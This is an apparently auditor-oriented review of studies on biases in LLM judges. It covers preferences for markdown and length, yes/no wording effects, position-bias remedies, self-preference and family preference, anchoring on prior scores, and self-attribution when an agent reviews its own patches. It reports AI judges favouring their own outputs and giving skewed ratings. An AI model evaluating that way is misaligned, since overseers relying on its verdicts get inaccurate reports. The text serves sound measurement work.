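Soumik gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown with headings, bullet points and bold type. Each judge's score is the share of its verdicts for the markdown version minus the share for the plain one. The scores were 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Each version appeared in both slots, so position can't explain the preference.

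Markdown can also make an answer easier to read. Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs, and they preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o preferred it 53% of the time. Two annotators are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of these judges overvalue formatting.

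Formatting changes flipped only 2.9% of verdicts in the study by Chen and colleagues, but its judges scored one sentence at a time. Soumik's judges compared two answers of equal content, where a slight preference can decide the verdict.

### Two opposite results on length

Soumik also paired answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that added no new facts. Norman and colleagues instead measured the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict on the ordinary MT-Bench pairs. They found a correlation below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges and concluded that a preference for length has become a much smaller practical concern. The two studies have five judges in common.

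| Judge | Preference for the padded answer (Soumik) | Correlation of length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The first column is again a difference between two shares of verdicts. It comes from 50 pairs, so Claude's −0.12 amounts to six verdicts and could be chance, but Llama's +0.44 is too large to be chance. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) likewise found that wordier answers with the same meaning swayed judges of images and text more than order did.

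Both results can hold because they measure different things. Padding an answer without changing its content estimates the effect of length itself. A correlation across ordinary pairs combines that effect with every other difference between long and short answers. A small preference for longer answers decides only close pairs, and if the longer answers in a dataset are often worse in other ways, that preference and the difference in quality can cancel out.

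That explanation is less convincing for MT-Bench. Chen and colleagues could predict 67.4% of its human votes from surface features such as length. Suppose longer answers won two thirds of the votes and a judge agreed with five sixths of the votes, whatever the length. The judge would then pick the longer answer about 61% of the time, a correlation of about 0.2. Ties and the use of exact lengths would lower that, but it is hard to see how they could lower it to 0.003. Recording length differences by slot but verdicts by answer would produce values near zero, because the two orders would cancel out. The 0.003 figure needs to be recalculated from the individual verdicts before anyone relies on it. Norman and colleagues themselves warn that it comes from a single prompt and does not show that length bias is gone.

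A judge that resists padding should still reward completeness. Soumik tested this by cutting thorough answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the full version in 88% to 100% of pairs, so they all took the content of the extra text into account.

The judge's choices have to be counted by answer rather than by the position in which the answer appeared. In Soumik's set, the padded version came first in 34 of the 50 pairs, and an earlier analysis that mixed up position and length had inflated the length effects.

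### Asking whether an answer is correct or incorrect

An auditor can test a judge that grades one answer at a time by reversing the question, since there is no answer order to swap. A judge that answers "yes" to "Is this answer truthful?" should answer "no" to "Is this answer not truthful?" Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) put such pairs of questions to 14 judges in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*. The questions covered truthfulness, toxicity, grammar and whether a response would help someone do something prohibited.

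Every judge contradicted itself at times. GPT-5-mini did so least, on 5.7% of items on average, while re-running an identical prompt changed only 0.8% of its verdicts. The rate was 5.8% for GPT-5, 7.6% for GPT-4o and 23.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the smallest models exceeded 50%, the rate expected from random answers. GPT-5 did worst on prohibited help, at 10.7%. In one case, it judged that a description of a violent video game provided usable guidance because the description was specific. When the question was reversed, it judged that the description avoided providing usable guidance because it was too general.

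A model can contradict itself by answering yes to two opposite questions or no to both, and models lean toward one or the other. By the paper's formulas, about four fifths of GPT-5's contradictions were two noes, while about four fifths of Llama 3.3 70B's were two yeses. The wording of a safety check therefore affects which mistakes the judge makes. A judge that leans toward "no" will miss more violations if asked whether a response gives dangerous help, and raise more false alarms if asked whether the response avoids giving it.

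Reversing the question doesn't by itself show what the judge is leaning toward. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that in an ordinary yes/no question the verdict, the word "yes" and the first position coincide. Huang varied them separately by reversing the question, printing "no" before "yes", and replacing the words with other labels. Ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families answered questions about 20 moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials.

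The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the word used for a verdict and its place in the list. By contrast, several of the newest models hardly changed their answers when the question was simply reversed, but favoured one verdict by up to 0.42, whatever its word or place. A simple reversal test would have missed this. The tests used moral dilemmas, which have no agreed answer, so the effects may be smaller when a judge checks facts. To get round the problem, Huang also proposes that the model state its decision in free text and a second model transcribe it into a verdict. Two families of transcribing models agreed on 99.3% of the decisions that both scored.

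### What the remedies gain and cost

The typed decision models still followed the order of the answers when told to ignore it. If a judge returns a probability or a graded score, averaging its results over both orders removes this effect, because each answer appears once in each slot. Lukassen and colleagues found that averaging doubled the cost and changed the typed models' accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

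When the judge returns only a winner, the usual method is to run it with the answers in both orders, keep the verdict if the two runs agree, and otherwise declare a tie. Soumik compared this with other remedies. Step-by-step prompting asks for an analysis before the verdict, and the combined method uses a rubric, step-by-step analysis and both orders. The first figure in each cell is agreement with human labels on 400 MT-Bench pairs. The second is accuracy on about 200 LLMBar pairs, in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing.

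| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders, else tie | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |

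The combined method raised agreement on MT-Bench by 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini Flash, and both gains remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But it lowered Llama's score on LLMBar by 13 points. A rubric alone had little effect on agreement on MT-Bench, with changes between −1.0 and +2.2 points.

LLMBar tests sensitivity, since a judge has to notice the real difference between the answers to do well. Declaring a tie whenever the verdict reversed with the order of the answers lowered every judge's accuracy on LLMBar, but the judges didn't become worse at telling good answers from bad. On such a pair, a single run is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it earns half a point on average, while a tie earns nothing. GPT-4o lost 11 points, about what one would expect if it reversed 22% of the pairs. Breaking those ties at random would restore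 the accuracy. On MT-Bench, where some of the human labels are ties, declaring ties can raise a judge's score. An auditor should therefore decide how much harm a tie would do in the actual use before choosing this remedy.

A judge's agreement with people can improve while a bias remains. With the combined method, Claude's agreement with people improved by 11.5 points, but its preference for markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Step-by-step prompting cut that preference to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro. No method reduced the length bias of every judge. If formatting isn't part of the criterion, converting both answers to plain text before judging is simpler and removes the cue.

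Asking for reasoning can also make order effects worse. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared judges' scores in the two orders and found fewer extreme differences without step-by-step reasoning.

A stricter prompt tells the judge to declare a tie unless it has good grounds for a preference. This carries the most obvious risk of making the judge miss real differences. When Usami and colleagues tested such a prompt, Qwen2.5-32B stopped preferring either of two equally good answers, which it had done in 26% of comparisons. But it picked the better of two slightly different answers only 50% of the time, down from 94%, and declared a tie on the rest. On 102 fresh questions, its success rate fell from 82% to 59%. Two other judges, Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-120b, lost less than three points on the same questions, so the loss depends on the judge and has to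 be measured each time.

Training can make a judge somewhat more resistant to misleading cues. Zhou and colleagues trained judges on pairs in which the rejected answer carries the cue, and report that bias fell while general judging ability was largely preserved. General ability is a looser check than the one by Usami and colleagues, because a judge can keep its average accuracy on a broad benchmark and still become less sensitive to small differences. *FairJudge* (2026) uses pairs of judgments on the same case with changes that don't affect meaning, and also rewards a judge when its individual scores agree with its pairwise choices. An auditor who adopts a trained judge should rerun the evidence edits and include pairs in which the better answer carries the cue, because a judge trained only to reject answers with citations or confident wording could have learned to penalise those features.

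## Tests for self-preference

Self-preference means favouring one's own output beyond what its quality warrants. Counting how often a judge picks its own answers can't measure this, because those answers may be better. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly, a rival answers 50% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The model alone is right on 40% of the questions, and the rival alone on 10%. If the model then judges the pairs with exactly one right answer, it should pick its own in 80% of them.

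*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei et al., 2025) tested 11 judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on maths, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked with an answer key or a test program. Judges that solved more of the problems picked their own answers more often, and they also judged more accurately. In maths pairs with exactly one correct solution, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the times it picked its own. But when only the other model's solution was correct, Qwen still picked its own 86% of the time.

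That 86% may not reflect strong self-preference, because a model is least able to judge answers to the questions it gets wrong, and it might have accepted the same mistake from any author.

### Recognition and familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models show self-preference because they recognise their own text. GPT-4 could tell its own news summaries from those of people and two other models 73.5% of the time. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after training on 500 examples. Among the trained versions, those that were better at recognising their own text tended to prefer it more strongly.

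The study had no human ratings of quality, but it found that when two models judged the same pairs of summaries, one written by each model, the rates at which they picked their own added up to more than 100%. The true win rates must add up to 100%, so at least one model was favouring itself, though this doesn't show which one or why. The researchers also swapped the labels that named the author of each summary. On one of two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary wrongly labelled as theirs. This is a reaction to claimed authorship, as when a conversation presents work as the judge's own, and it doesn't require the judge to recognise the text.

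Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that self-preference comes from familiarity rather than recognition. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict each successive word of a text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Most of the open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, and to a similar degree whether or not the models had written the answers themselves. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so favouring familiar text would produce self-preference even if the model did not recognise the text as its own. They could not compute perplexities for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference in their tests.

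### Splitting the bias into two kinds of error

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define a judge's bias as the rate at which it picks its own answers minus the rate at which they are actually better. Let w be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better, u the rate at which it picks its own losing answers, and v the rate at which it picks its own winning answers. The judge then picks itself in wv + (1 − w)u of all pairs. Subtracting w gives

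bias = (1 − w)u − w(1 − v).

The bias is the share of pairs in which the judge wrongly picks its own answer, minus the share in which it wrongly rejects it. If the judge's answer deserves to win in 60% of pairs, and the judge picks it in 90% of those pairs and 35% of the rest, the bias is 0.4 × 0.35 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14 − 0.06 = 0.08. This is the difference between the 68% of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer and the 60% in which it should.

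A judge can show a positive bias even when authorship has no effect on its verdicts. Suppose it gets 20% of all pairs wrong, whoever wrote the answers. Then u is 0.2, v is 0.8, and the bias is 0.2 × (1 − 2w). If its own answers win only 30% of the time, the bias is again 0.08. The judge will appear to favour its own answers if they win less than half the time, and to disfavour them if they win more than half.

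The size of the measured bias also depends heavily on the formula. In Wataoka and colleagues' data, people preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs and the rival's in 278. GPT-4 agreed with them on 94.5% of the first group and 42.5% of the second, and Wataoka and colleagues report the difference, 0.52, as its bias. By the formula above, GPT-4 wrongly picked itself 160 times and wrongly rejected itself 108 times, so its bias is 52 in 2,238, or 0.023. GPT-4 was poor at recognising its own losses, but it had so few that these errors hardly changed its overall win rate.

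Errors in the human labels could explain some of the low agreement. Suppose one model's answers are better in 95% of pairs, and people mislabel 10% of pairs at random. Then about two thirds of the pairs labeled as losses for that model are actually wins, so a perfect judge would agree with only 32% of the loss labels.

### Replacing the judge's answer with an equally wrong one

Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on u, the rate at which a judge picks its own losing answers, and compare it with a control:

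1. Take a question on which the judge's answer lost to a rival's, according to the answer key.
2. Find other models whose answers to that question also lost to the same rival answer.
3. Have the judge compare its own losing answer with the rival's in both orders, and average the probability it gives to its own.
4. Do the same with each of the other models' losing answers in place of the judge's own.
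5. Subtract the average from step 4 from the result of step 3, and average the differences over all the questions.

A judge that errs only because the questions are hard should pick its own wrong answers about as often as other models' wrong answers. If the judge in the worked example picked other models' losing answers at a rate of 0.30, only 0.05 of its 0.35 rate for its own losing answers would be self-preference. That would contribute 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 to the bias.

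The researchers repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 16 models and nine datasets. About half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. The table shows some results, with the average probability each judge gave to losing answers. The fourth column is the third minus the difference the paper reports.

| Judge | Dataset | Its own losing answers | Other models' losing answers | Difference (points) |
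|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | QuALITY (reading) | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU (facts) | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval (chat) | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU (facts) | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |

Llama-3.1-8B's apparent self-preference on the reading questions disappeared, because it favored other models' wrong answers even more than its own. More than half of Gemma's remained. Qwen's result is also significant, but it is based on only 20 questions.

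The paper describes its main figure, 89.6%, in two ways. The abstract can be read as saying that 89.6% of the measured self-preference comes from findings that stayed significant. The introduction attributes the 89.6% to the judges' uncertainty, and the conclusion says that 10.4% exceeds the control. The detailed results support the introduction and conclusion, because the percentage reductions average 89.6% across all datasets except the two of news summaries. Some of those reductions are above 100%, as with Llama on the reading questions, so the average doesn't mean that each judge keeps about a tenth of its apparent bias.

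Uncertainty is a plausible explanation for the part the control removes, and it fits the finding that the judges were about as uncertain when comparing other models' wrong answers as when comparing their own. But a judge could also be confident in a mistake it shares with another model, and the control would remove that effect too.

Even with this control, a judge may also favour its own text because it agrees with the final answer. It presumably rates its own wrong answer as correct, while the other model may have given a different wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacements that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over maths, facts and code, the difference was still 13.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B, so agreement with the final answer can't fully explain the difference for these three. The other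 eight judges showed no positive difference in this check.

Two answers with the same outcome can still differ in quality, especially when there is no answer key. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 scored its own losing summaries 22.8 points lower than other models' losing summaries. But the other summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and may have been better even though they also lost, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 is biased against itself.

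The control also weakens the evidence that reasoning before a verdict reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first. In the controlled tests, reasoning reduced Llama-3.3-70B's difference on MMLU from 23.3 to 9.7 points but increased Qwen2.5-7B's difference on MATH500 from 9.4 to 18.9 points.

### Using other models as the answer key

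Many judging tasks have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as a "gold judgment". A judge's bias is the rate at which it picks its own answers minus the rate at which the gold judgment favors them. The gold judgment favored Qwen2.5-72B's answer over Llama-3.1-70B's in 54.5% of pairs, while Qwen picked its own answer in 52.3%, so Qwen underrated its own answers by 2.2 percentage points. Llama picked Qwen's answer in 50.0% of pairs, so comparing only the two models' verdicts would have suggested that one of them slightly preferred its own answers.

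The same study concluded that larger models are less biased. In comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B, the bias was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for the 14B version. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same data, the larger model showed more bias. The 0.5B model gave its own losing answers a probability of 49.8% and other models' losing answers 50.0%, so it was practically guessing. A model that guesses and loses nearly every comparison will pick its own answers more than 40 points too often. The 14B model favoured its own losing answers by 9.2 points.

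Gold judgments are only useful if the gold judges' own biases are small or cancel out. Suppose a judge's own answers deserve to win half the time, but the judge picks them 58% of the time. If the gold judges favor the same style and pick those answers 56% of the time, the measured bias is two points instead of eight. If the gold judges favor the rival's style, the measured bias will be too large. Using several gold judges doesn't help if they all favor the same style.

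Chen, Wang and colleagues compared their gold judgments with human verdicts on 100 pairs of answers, and the two agreed on 74. The overall win rates were close, at 66% and 63%. But both answers in each pair came from Llama models, so the comparison can't show whether the gold judges favour Qwen's or Gemma's answers over Llama's.

The problem is worse if the gold judges include the judge under test or another model from its family. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used a five-model panel as the reference for medical conversations. They acknowledge that this understates the bias, because the panel includes a member of every family they tested.

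### Comparing answers of equal quality

If two answers are equally good, a judge without self-preference should pick its own about half the time. Yang, Hu and colleagues (*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, 2026) had GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro give scores out of 10 to 2,000 answers by 20 other models. They treated two answers to a question as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it picked its own both times. As a baseline, they subtracted how often the same judge picked a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

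LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, which gives a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own both times in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, for a bias of −0.229. Of the 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers, and three had a bias close to zero.

The baseline corrects for verdicts that change with the order of the answers. It doesn't remove general preferences for a style, although the paper says it does. Each answer in a baseline pair takes a turn as the designated one, so a perfectly consistent judge picks the designated answer exactly half the time, whatever style it prefers. If such a judge prefers bullet points and always writes them, it may pick its own answers in nearly every equal pair, yet its baseline is still 50%. The result is still useful for a leaderboard, where this judge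 would inflate its own rank, but it doesn't show that the judge recognises its own work.

The method also relies on accurate scores. The two scoring models differed on average by 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the tolerance for calling two answers equal. On deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with the classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time. If the scoring models overrate Claude's style, its answers would tend to be slightly worse than the ones they are paired with, and Claude would be right to reject them.

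Yang, Hu and colleagues also tried a remedy on four of the judges that favoured their own answers. Each judge picked a winner separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won on most of these criteria won overall. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, and the judges could still identify clearly better answers.

### Hiding who wrote the answer

Hiding authorship works as a test only if self-preference depends on features that reveal the author, and an edit can remove those features without changing the answer's quality. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had a separate model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Five judges, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4-Maverick, then compared answers to reading questions. After the edit, they recognised their own answers less often, and when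 their own answer was wrong, they picked the correct one more often.

Mahbub and Feng found good evidence that the edits affected something specific to how a judge evaluates its own text, rather than just making the answers worse. When they showed the same edited answers to judges that had not written them, those judges' preferences changed much less.

Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer in its own style. This should have removed the remaining stylistic clues, but self-recognition and self-preference both rose. They conclude that without a difference in style, the judge picked the answer it agreed with. This is plausible, but the judge may also have weakened the rival's answer by paraphrasing it. Having a third model paraphrase both answers would avoid that imbalance.

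A further test swapped the explanations, pairing the judge's wrong answer with the rival's reasoning and the rival's correct answer with the judge's reasoning. The three stronger judges became more likely to pick the correct answer, so they were favouring explanations they had written even when these supported an answer they had rejected. The two weaker judges became less accurate. Both familiar style and agreement with the judge's own answer can therefore influence a verdict, and hiding authorship addresses only style.

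In the study by Chen, Wang and colleagues, rewriting both answers in one new style had a similar effect. With DeepSeek-V3 as the rewriter, the bias of Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. An auditor who uses this remedy must still check that rewriting preserved the differences in quality the judge is supposed to detect.

### Preference for related models

A judge may also favour answers by models from its own family, which share much of their training. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families compare answers from the same four families, producing 9,312 verdicts. The table shows how much support each family's answers received, counting a win in both orders as 100% and a split or tie as 50%.

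| Family of the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference (points) | Own judge's support for its family minus its support for the others (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

The last column is a misleading measure of family preference because it also reflects answer quality. Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, so the Qwen judge looks strongly biased and the Yi judge does not. Comparing how different judges treat the same answers avoids this problem, and by that measure the two judges are equally biased. The preference did not shrink when the researchers took human verdicts into account.

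Same-family text was also more familiar to the judges, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for text from other families. Controlling for familiarity reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues warn that familiarity doesn't necessarily cause 61% of the effect, because something else could make a text both more predictable and more appealing to a judge. A causal test would change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality fixed.

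These judges were old and unreliable, and overall their verdicts changed with the order of the answers in 55% of pairs. Results for newer judges are mixed. Pombal and colleagues had judges check code against individual tests, and GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. Authorship alone can't be assumed to explain that ratio, because the failures were on different tests and GPT-5's were probably on harder ones. On medical conversations the ratio was 1.54 for GPT-5. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it was 1.71 on code but 0.90 on medical conversations. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, a November 2026 study covering several subjects, found almost no self-preference in Claude Haiku 4.5 and more in a Gemma 4 model.

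In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 graded explanations of how parts of a neural network work. On one measure, each judge scored its own model higher than the other judge did, but this pattern was not consistent on the second measure. An auditor therefore can't reuse a self-preference figure from another subject or measure, even for the same judge.

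### Choosing a judge from another family

When the systems being compared come from different families, a judge from outside those families is safer. Awuni and colleagues found that when one member of a panel shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel. If both candidates come from the judge's family, the family preference may largely cancel out, although the judge may still favour itself or the model most closely related to it.

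A judge may not be independent of a candidate even if different companies made them. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one model family for judging but notes that models' training data overlap. A candidate trained on the judge's outputs may also write much as the judge does. Auditors should therefore ask what data the candidates were trained on and, if the judge's token probabilities are available, measure how predictable each candidate's answers are to the judge.

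Adding a second model from the same family may help little. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a second Qwen model raised accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0% when the prompt contained a misleading appeal to authority. A second model from another family did better on three of the four biases tested, but the best choice depended on the bias. Pombal and colleagues found that panels of models from different families reduced self-preference without removing it, and the models in a panel can also make the same mistakes.

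An outside judge is useful only if it can do the task. An auditor should first test the candidate judges on cases with known answers, then have the accurate ones grade the same set of real answers. If a judge favours answers from its own model family more than equally accurate outside judges do, the auditor should exclude it from comparisons involving that family. If the only accurate judge is related to a model being compared, the auditor can use the control with equally wrong answers to measure how much the judge favours its own errors, and people should decide the close cases.

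## Tests for earlier verdicts and the judge's own earlier work

A judge often sees the result of an earlier judgment before it gives its own. A program that has a model revise its answer until it passes may show the judge the previous score. A person or a cheaper model may have screened the work and left a note. A coding agent may also review a change it wrote moments earlier in the same conversation. To test whether such context affects the verdict, an auditor can keep the work the same and change the earlier verdict or where the work appears in the conversation.

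### A low score from an earlier round

Anchoring is the influence of an earlier score or verdict on a new one. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people spin a wheel of fortune and then estimate what percentage of African countries belonged to the UN. People estimated 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges for a similar effect. Each judge scored the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. GPT-5.2 wrote the texts, and the researchers checked that they were of moderate to good quality. The first prompt gave only the task, the text and the rubric. The second added that the text was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random from 0 to 3.99 so that it was always a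 fail. The table compares the third prompt with the first.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

For seven of the eight judges, the 95% interval for the change in score lies below zero, though only barely for Gemma and Llama-3.3-70B. Claude's interval is wide, from −1.14 to −0.25. The researchers ran each prompt hundreds of times, so they know the average score of each text precisely, but 20 texts are too few to show how much the effect varies with the material. Scores for code reviews hardly changed (−0.05 on average), while scores for summaries, creative writing and factual answers fell by about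 0.3.

The judges did not know that the prior scores were random, and a failing score for an earlier draft is some evidence, though weak, about the revised one. The study therefore can't show how much of the drop was an overreaction.

### Whether the number itself matters

The third prompt differs from the second in its layout and attempt number as well as its prior score. "Attempt 4" alone might suggest that the writer keeps failing. To isolate the effect of the prior score, an auditor would have to change only that score, then repeat the test with an irrelevant number in its place.

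Kapetanovic and colleagues did the first of these with GPT-4.1 on two texts and got different results. On a piece of creative writing, the average score was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when it gave a prior score. A prior score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. With the wheel of fortune, by contrast, a higher number led to a higher estimate. GPT-4.1 may have treated any failing score simply as a sign that the work had failed before.

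On a summary, by contrast, the size of the prior score clearly affected GPT-4.1's score, which rose by 0.27 for each extra point of prior score. At that rate, a prior score of 1.0 would give a result almost 0.8 points lower than a prior score of 3.9, a gap larger than the average drop of 0.43 on that text.

Every prior score was a fail, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high prior score would raise the new one. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) suggests that earlier approval can raise scores. In every configuration tested, feedback from readers or a previous judge raised the scores that typed decision models gave.

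In a real revision loop, the earlier verdict may also change the work. If a low score leads the writer to improve the text and the judge to mark it down, the two effects may cancel out. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* addresses a similar problem with the opinions of other AI agents. It shows the same opinions to the model revising an answer and to the judge, and separates the change in the answer from the change in the rating. To do the same for earlier scores, an auditor could have the judge rate both the original and the revised text, each with and without the earlier score.

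### Earlier labels on real messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested labels instead of scores. They used 441 messages from a company's system for checking messaging campaigns. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and a Llama-3-8B classifier had classified about half of them correctly. GPT-4.1 then classified them again.

The classifier had mislabelled 222 messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of them when it saw no history but only 25 when the prompt included the wrong label, so seeing that label prevented 48% of the corrections. Merely calling the message a revision had no such effect. Most of the remaining errors had another cause, though, because GPT-4.1 gave 66% of the 222 messages the same wrong label as the classifier even without seeing it.

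For each of the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers chose a wrong label and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It had classified 167 of the messages correctly without seeing the false label, and it switched to that label on 17 of them (10.18%) when shown it. Some of those 17 changes could be random variation, but random variation would also move some messages away from the false label. Agreement with the false labels across all 219 messages, which reflects changes in both directions, rose from 11.4% to 18.7%.

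### What warnings and reasoning did

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two obvious remedies with GPT-4.1 on the summary. They told the judge to disregard the history, and they made it analyse each criterion before scoring.

| Prompt | Score with no history | Score with a prior score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Warning to disregard history | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

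The warning mainly made GPT-4.1 score more generously, since it raised the score by about as much without a history to disregard as with one. An auditor who compared only the scores in the third column would wrongly conclude that the warning had undone half of the damage. The warning did stop the size of the prior score from mattering, while step-by-step analysis made it matter almost twice as much.

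The warning worked better with labels. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 219 messages was 74.4% with or without the false label, and it adopted the false label for 7 of the 163 messages it got right without it. With step-by-step analysis, it adopted the false label for 20 of 149, and its accuracy was lower even without a label. A remedy that works for one type of verdict therefore needs a new test before it is used for another. If the judge doesn't need the earlier verdict, leaving it out of the prompt is safer than either remedy.

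### Verdicts on other pieces of work

A verdict on a different piece of work can also affect a judge. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) grew out of a case in which someone added one example of a four-point answer to a judge's prompt, and the scores of unrelated answers shifted. Such an example is supposed to show the judge what four points means, so the shift isn't necessarily a fault. Comparing the judge's scores with human scores, before and after adding the example, would show whether it helped.

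Some systems save money by having a judge assess many items in one conversation. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted or rejected 30 research proposals in a row, in 200 random orders. It accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came after an acceptance. Each verdict seems to push the next one the other way, which is the opposite of anchoring.

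Part of that gap would appear even if no verdict influenced another. Suppose a judge always accepts the same 21 of the 30 proposals, whatever their order. After a rejection, 21 of the other 29 proposals are ones it accepts, or 72.4%. After an acceptance, 20 of the other 29 are, or 69.0%, which is 3.4 points lower. The observed gap was 6.4 points, with a 95% interval from 3.9 to 8.9, so the previous verdict probably had an effect, but possibly only half as large as the raw figures suggest. Assessing each proposal in a new conversation would remove that effect.

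### Judging work in the judge's own turn

Self-attribution bias means that a judge rates the same work more favourably when the conversation presents it as the judge's own earlier output. Unlike a preference for its own style, this bias can change the rating even when the text stays the same.

Khullar and colleagues had models write patches, which are small changes to a program, for real software problems. They ran each project's tests to see which patches worked. The models then rated how likely each patch was to be correct, in three formats. In the baseline, the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the second format, it appeared in the model's own previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the patch and the rating were part of the same response.

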